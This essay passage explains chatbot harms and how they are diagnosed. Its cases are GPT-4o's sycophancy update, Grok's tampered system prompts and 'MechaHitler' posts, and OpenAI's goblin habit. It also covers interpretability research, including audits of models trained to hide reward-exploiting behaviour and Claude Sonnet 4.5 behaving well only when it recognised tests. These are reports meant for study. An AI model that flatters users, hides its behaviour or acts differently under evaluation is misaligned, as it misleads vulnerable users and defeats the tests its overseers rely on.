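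Thirty-eight patients are 0.07% of the 54,000, but the rate among chatbot users is unknown because a keyword search can't show how many patients used one. If a tenth did, the rate among them would be 0.7%. Harmful use was also counted only if a member of staff wrote it down. The number of such notes rose during the study, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Healthcare in Europe that part of the rise probably came from greater awareness among staff. He also thinks the study found only a small part of the problem.

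Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, used health records from an American medical centre to estimate how common cases of AI psychosis are. They describe the earlier evidence as mostly case reports, opinion pieces and simulations, apart from one Danish analysis. Reviews can make this literature look larger than it is. For example, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* labels an expert commentary "Case 21" and a review article "Case 22".

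Public incident databases cover a wider range of events but have the same problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that describes and classifies events partly with AI. Its entry for the Danish study, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), counts all 38 patients as one incident. It also states that chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides, which a search of clinical notes can't establish. Another entry, *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), covers a temporary bug in the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Because each of these counts as one incident, the total doesn't measure the harm chatbots do very well. The databases are more useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong.

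### Causes at different levels

Once it is clear how a model behaved, the next step is to explain why. If a chatbot praises a bad business plan, for example, there are several possible explanations, and more than one can be true.

| Possible cause | Why the chatbot praised the plan | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The product's standing instructions call for supportive replies | Delete the instruction |
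| Reward signal | Training gave agreeable replies higher scores | Retrain with different scores |
| Training data | The model learned from texts full of praise | Retrain without those texts |
| Users' demand | Users ask for encouragement | Submit the same plan with a request for criticism |
| Product incentives | The company gains when users enjoy the chat and come back | Stop using popularity to decide which version to release |

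An explanation at one level is good enough if changing only that level changes the outcome as predicted. The relevant outcome depends on the goal. A developer who wants to stop the praise by tomorrow only needs to know that deleting one sentence from the system prompt will work, but may need to know what happened in training to keep the praise out of the next model.

A successful fix doesn't always reveal what caused the problem. For example, a new instruction can suppress a habit that came from training, and the habit will return if someone removes the instruction.

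### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI first trains its chat models to imitate good sample answers, then trains them further with several reward signals. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It had also seen the model's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

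Before the release, the update generally did well on tests with prepared prompts, but none of OpenAI's required tests tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares users given a new version with other users, and those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though their concerns were more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favourable figures and released the update.

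The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on users' approval, which flattery tends to increase. The testers' impressions did not rely on users' approval.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but users soon complained. One pretended to have an eating disorder and received affirmations celebrating hunger, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

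OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin", but compared the fuller explanation OpenAI published on 2 May to a good report on a service outage.

The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the increase in flattery, since OpenAI says the restored version was more balanced. It can't show which change was responsible, because it undid all of them at once. To test the thumbs signal, OpenAI could have retrained the model with every change except that one, but neither account reports such a test. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

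The update also can't explain all the harm people associate with GPT-4o's flattery. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions before April, though the update made this much worse.

### Grok's instructions

A change to a system prompt takes effect without retraining, so this level is the easiest to test. On 14 May 2025, Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one user had asked about a baseball player's statistics. According to CNBC Africa, CNBC got such replies using several accounts.

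xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. It reversed the change, and Grok seemed normal the next day. An instruction could easily produce the same subject in unrelated conversations, with a sudden start and a sudden end, so xAI's explanation is convincing as far as the model's behaviour is concerned.

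An unauthorised prompt change would explain Grok's replies about "white genocide", but not how such a change could happen at xAI. The company said that the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that xAI did not name the person responsible. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Restoring the prompt after that incident fixed Grok's replies but did not prevent the next unauthorised change.

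In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update on 7 July had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI used ablations, which remove parts of a system to see what changes, to identify three instructions as responsible: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post, and to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. In a hateful thread, a reply that followed these instructions could easily be hateful too.

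Ablation directly tests an explanation at this level, but xAI's statement gave no figures for how much each line mattered. There were also other explanations. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had told Grok in its public instructions not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Solomon Messing of New York University, whom Engadget interviewed for *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* before xAI gave its full statement, thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt.

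Training and the prompt could both have mattered. An instruction to match the tone of a post might make one model rude and another praise Hitler, depending on their training. Giving the three lines to other companies' models in the same threads would show how much the posts depended on Grok's training. xAI's explanation is enough to stop the July posts, but it doesn't rule out that other instructions or users' prompts could bring them back. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) reports that X was investigating new racist posts by Grok in March 2026, though these may have had a different cause.

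Material that a model finds online can also affect its replies. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme, so publicity about an earlier failure contributed to this one.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's most detailed explanation of this kind concerns a mostly harmless habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that mentions of creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. According to Futurism's *Creature Feature*, users noticed the habit too, some because newer models kept describing software bugs as goblins.

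OpenAI traced the cause in four steps.

1. It looked at where the word appeared. Replies in the optional "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt, made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblins. That is about 78 times as many per response as in the rest, which made a general internet fashion an unlikely cause.
2. It compared replies to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to replies with the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.
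3. It tracked the words over the course of training. They became more common without the Nerdy prompt too, by nearly the same proportion as with it.
4. It searched the sample answers used to train GPT-5.5 and found many goblins. Developers can reuse a model's replies as training data, so one model's habit can pass to the next.

Two later events help separate the causes. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's replies. But GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4. The Nerdy prompt can't explain that increase, but it fits a habit passed on through training, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

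OpenAI then told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins in Codex, its programming tool, unless they were clearly relevant. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which also covers raccoons and pigeons. The habit came from training, but the instruction controls it. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the references back.

OpenAI has also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. If its explanation is right, models trained afterwards should mention goblins less, but OpenAI's account gives no results for such a model. The investigation relied on replies, scores and training data, not on the model's internal computations.

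### What outsiders can check

Journalists could reproduce Grok's replies in May, and anyone could read the Codex instruction, but outsiders could not check OpenAI's reward scores, training data and A/B results, or xAI's ablations. Developers also decide which explanations to publish, and some explanations suit them better than others. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that in July xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model. A faulty prompt is less embarrassing than a faulty model, so there is reason to want the ablation results. OpenAI's admission that it had overruled its testers is easier to believe because it made the company look bad. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o discusses whether commercial pressure affected that decision.

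The explanations also cover what the models wrote much better than how it affected people. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time of the GPT-4o update. OpenAI acknowledged that such flattery could affect mental health and encourage risky behaviour, but neither account includes an estimate of how many people it harmed.

OpenAI could have learned something about this from its own A/B test. Such tests usually assign users at random, so the company could have compared the later conversations of users with and without the update for signs of decisions they regretted, such as quitting a job or stopping a medication.

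## Whether explaining a consequence requires looking inside the model

OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery and ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to their likely causes without analysing what happens inside the models. Whether that approach is enough depends on what needs explaining. Suppose people consult chatbots about their quarrels, and fewer quarrels end in reconciliation. A full explanation has to cover why the model sided with the user, why its agreement made the user less willing to apologise, and why this happened often enough to reduce reconciliation across the population.

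Interpretability explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, so it can directly explain only why the model sided with the user. Someone who understood those computations completely would still need experiments with people to learn how a person reacts to flattery, and would still not know how many people ask a chatbot about their quarrels.

Interpretability could still help with the experiments. If researchers could reduce sycophancy inside a model and leave everything else unchanged, they could randomly assign people to the altered or the original version and attribute any difference in outcomes to sycophancy. So far, changing one trait has often changed others too.

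### Reading and changing internal activity

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in many layers before it produces the next word. Researchers with access to the model can record these numbers, and they often find that a concept such as honesty corresponds to a direction, a weighted combination of the numbers that is higher when the text involves that concept.

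A **probe** is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. For example, researchers could record the activations while the model processes men's and women's résumés, then train a probe to predict the applicant's gender. If the probe works, the activations contain information about gender, but the model may not use it when recommending someone for an interview.

Researchers have to decide in advance what a probe should look for, but a **sparse autoencoder** produces its own list of candidates. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a very large collection. Amodei explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that this is necessary because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so most single neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words. Many features match something a person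 can name, such as "genres of music that express discontent". Anthropic, which Amodei runs, found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and used an AI system to label them. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts.

**Steering** means changing a model's activations and observing how its output changes. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Unlike a probe, steering can therefore show that a feature affects behaviour.

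### Hiring bias that instructions did not remove

Earlier studies gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in the applicant's apparent race or gender, and found that instructing the models not to discriminate removed the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this, then made the task more realistic by adding a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points despite the anti-bias instructions, always in favour of Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

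The models' written reasoning did not show that apparent race or gender affected their decisions. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models, whose internals anyone can access.

1. They recorded activations on short artificial scenarios that differed only in the person's race or gender.
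2. They subtracted one group's average activations from the other's, with some rescaling, to get a direction for race and another for gender.
3. They found the midpoint between the two groups' average values along each direction.
4. While the model read real résumés, they moved every activation to the midpoint along both directions, in every layer.

For one direction, the edit is

new activation = v − (v·u − b) × u

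where v is the original activation, u is the direction with length 1, v·u is the activation's value along that direction, and b is the midpoint. If the averages for the two races are 2 and 6, then b is 4. An activation with a value of 6 drops by 2, one with a value of 2 rises by 2, and the direction no longer distinguishes the groups.

The edit kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every setting tested, and typically below 1. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

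Models favoured applicants in the alumni networks of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory. They might have been responding to race or to something else about the colleges, such as prestige. Race is the more likely explanation, because removing the race direction, which was derived from texts unrelated to these colleges, greatly reduced the preference. Deleting names from résumés would therefore not be enough to prevent this kind of bias.

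However, Karvonen and Marks discovered the bias with simpler methods, by changing names and counting interview recommendations. They suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's company description were causing it, so they deleted the phrases, but the bias remained. The edit doesn't explain why adding a company description brings the bias back, or why it favours the groups it does. The study also measured only the model's recommendations, which no employer acted on.

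### Side effects of steering

In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues (2024) tested whether sparse autoencoder features would allow equally precise changes. They steered Claude 3 Sonnet by turning 29 features up and down, and gave it multiple-choice tests of social bias and general knowledge. Moderate steering did little damage to the model's knowledge, but stronger steering could make it unusable.

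The features did not always have the effects their labels suggested. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion shifted answers about immigration by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigration shifted them by 3.9. Researchers label a feature by the texts in which it is active, and Durmus and colleagues point out that such a label may not describe the feature's effect on the output.

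Steering with two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories tested. But in preliminary experiments on political questions, ordinary prompts were about as effective and precise as steering. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a separate study of another model, also found that steering reduced performance.

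These side effects are a problem for the sycophancy experiment suggested above. If reducing sycophancy also made the model colder or less knowledgeable, the researchers could not tell which change had affected people. They would first need to measure how else the model's behaviour had changed.

Internal directions can also help before a model is trained. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) found directions for character traits, including sycophancy, and used them to flag training data likely to strengthen those traits. A developer could check new data this way before an update like GPT-4o's, but the check would catch only traits that somebody had thought to look for.

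### Searching for hidden behaviour

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues secretly trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward signal, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded could examine both the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth, which failed, could only send it prompts. According to Amodei, some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability. But the experiment can't show that they needed interpretability, because the fourth team lacked the training data too.

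*AuditBench* distinguishes between the tools more clearly. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Llama model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. Several of these behaviours are relevant to societal consequences, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, fostering emotional attachment, and slightly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator chatted with each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

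With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied text openings and had the model under investigation continue them outside the chat format, where it was more likely to reveal the behaviour. This method requires no access to the model's internals.

How much the internal tools helped depended on how the models were trained. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had received weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. Where the training against confessing was stronger, the tools lowered success by nearly 4 points. A deployed model that learns to flatter from users' ratings is probably more like the models that learned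 from conversations, so these tools may do little to explain its flattery.

Some successes do not show up in the averages. One model criticised AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features led it to ask about regulation. With either of two tools that used only prompts, it succeeded in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped find this. The investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the users it invented often said they worked for Anthropic.

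#### When a model's explanation is misleading

A tool that examines a model's internals can seem to explain behaviour that the model would have described correctly if asked. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed a test to rule this out. They trained 720 small models to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten facts. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and some received no training in explaining. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's answers and had to predict the others.

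| What the investigator received | Correct explanation | No explanation training | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Answers and the model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Answers and the best internal method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Answers and sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

When the model explained itself correctly, asking it worked at least as well as any internal method. In the other two cases, the best internal method, which estimates how much each fact in the input contributed to the answer, improved predictions by about 4 or 5 points. Most of the other internal methods mainly detected which facts the input mentioned, whether or not those facts affected the decision. Similarly, a probe can detect an applicant's gender even if the model doesn't use it.

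Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on how much any internal tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information the tool provides about the model's next answer beyond what the model's earlier answers and explanation reveal. If I is zero, the tool does not improve accuracy, however detailed its picture of the internals. If I is 0.02 nats (a fair coin toss contains 0.69 nats), the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

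Both benchmarks use behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into a model, and the rules in *Pando* are much simpler than a tendency to flatter. The rankings may change as tools improve. For now, unless a prompting method with the same budget failed, an internal tool's success is not evidence that the tool was necessary.

### A model that recognised its tests

The strongest case for internal methods so far comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, when prompts had stopped giving useful answers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends, had unexpectedly dropped to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised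 one.

When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

The rate of misbehaviour with real users may differ from 8%. Subtracting the direction only partly removed the awareness, and the steering itself may have caused some of the misbehaviour. Still, the result shows that the 0% was unreliable. Conversation records could have shown this too, but only after people had started using the model.

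This matters for measuring societal consequences because many sycophancy tests also use artificial prompts. A model that recognises a made-up quarrel as a test may give franker advice than it gives a real user.

### Finding patterns in text

Sparse autoencoders can also help explain things other than models. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use them to look for patterns in collections of text. They convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and train a sparse autoencoder on these lists. They then select the features that best predict an outcome of interest, such as which headlines people click on, and have a language model describe each feature in words. These descriptions serve as hypotheses that researchers can test on other texts.

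*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) places its work in a growing literature on generating hypotheses for social science. The method could help researchers study whether language models have narrowed people's ideas. Researchers can count words to detect that press releases now contain "crucial" more often, but they have to know which words to count. Features might reveal a change in subject or argument that nobody had thought to measure, though they would not show that chatbots caused it.

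### The argument over necessity

Amodei considers it essential to understand models before they become much more powerful. Developers don't program a model's behaviour directly, so they can't easily predict it, and asking a model whether it is deceptive is unreliable because a deceptive model may lie. He adds that the law requires an explanation for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments. He hopes for something like a brain scan that would reveal most of a model's faults, and Anthropic aims for interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

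The Sonnet 4.5 case supports Amodei's argument that good behaviour under test can be misleading. *AuditBench* suggests that the tools are still far from reliably finding what is wrong inside a model, since most of them did not beat simple prompting even on models with a single planted fault. Amodei's argument is also mainly about deception and other dangers of very capable systems, so it gives less reason to think that interpretability is needed to explain flattery, which users noticed within days.

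In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) argues that researchers mostly use interpretability to explain behaviour after the fact, and that it has shown little ability to predict anything. He doubts it will be good at detecting deception and thinks working directly on each safety problem would achieve more. He says he deliberately overstated his claims to start a discussion.

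The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this is the wrong way to judge new science, because breakthroughs open up uses nobody could have imagined beforehand. Others argued that trustworthy safety tests would require interpretability, and the Sonnet 4.5 case later gave that argument some support. The hiring study also counts against Segerie's point about prediction, since an edit derived from short artificial scenarios worked on real résumés. His doubts about detecting hidden faults have held up better. He has since become more optimistic, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods that change internal directions. The results above support his optimism about directions more than about autoencoders.

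Nanda and colleagues used to aim for a nearly complete account of how models work and now consider that out of reach. They recommend starting with a practical problem and the simplest method that might solve it, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and moving to complex tools only when those fail. They had expected classifiers based on sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but found that they mostly did not. They still think autoencoders are good for making unexpected discoveries, but recommend building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

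This view fits the evidence best. Simple directions worked in the hiring and Sonnet 4.5 studies, the autoencoder in *AuditBench* was most useful for suggesting what to ask, and prompting was often better than either. But the fit is partly because Nanda and colleagues judge methods by the same kind of test as these studies. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if interpretability has to beat prompting on every task, only research that scores well will survive, and understanding will suffer. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. These are reasons to keep funding basic research, but they don't help someone who has to explain a chatbot's behaviour this year.

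### When to look inside

Looking inside a model is most useful when the model behaves differently in tests than it does in use. More test prompts of the same kind will not show how it behaves outside the tests, and records of real conversations are only available after release.

Looking inside the model can also help when several causes would produce the same outputs. Researchers should first try to separate the causes by changing the input, for example by swapping the names on a résumé. That is difficult when the causes occur together, as race and the choice of college did in the hiring study. Changing an internal direction can then provide evidence that researchers can't get by changing the input.

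Missing training records are another reason to look inside a model. OpenAI could search its reward scores and sample answers for goblins, so it had little need to study activations. A hospital that downloads an open model whose training data are secret can't do that, but it can examine the model's internals. Outsiders who study ChatGPT usually have access to neither the records nor the internals, so they have to rely on prompts, donated conversations and experiments.

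Finally, internal methods can help predict behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. An employer can't try every combination of job, company description and applicant, and in the hiring study small changes to the prompt made the bias disappear and return. The *Pando* results suggest that internal evidence is more useful when there are few examples of a model's behaviour. With three answers instead of ten, the best internal method's advantage grew to about 10 percentage points for models that gave no explanation or a false one. An employer would still need to check such predictions against the model's actual decisions, because other kinds of bias may not have a direction like those for race and gender.
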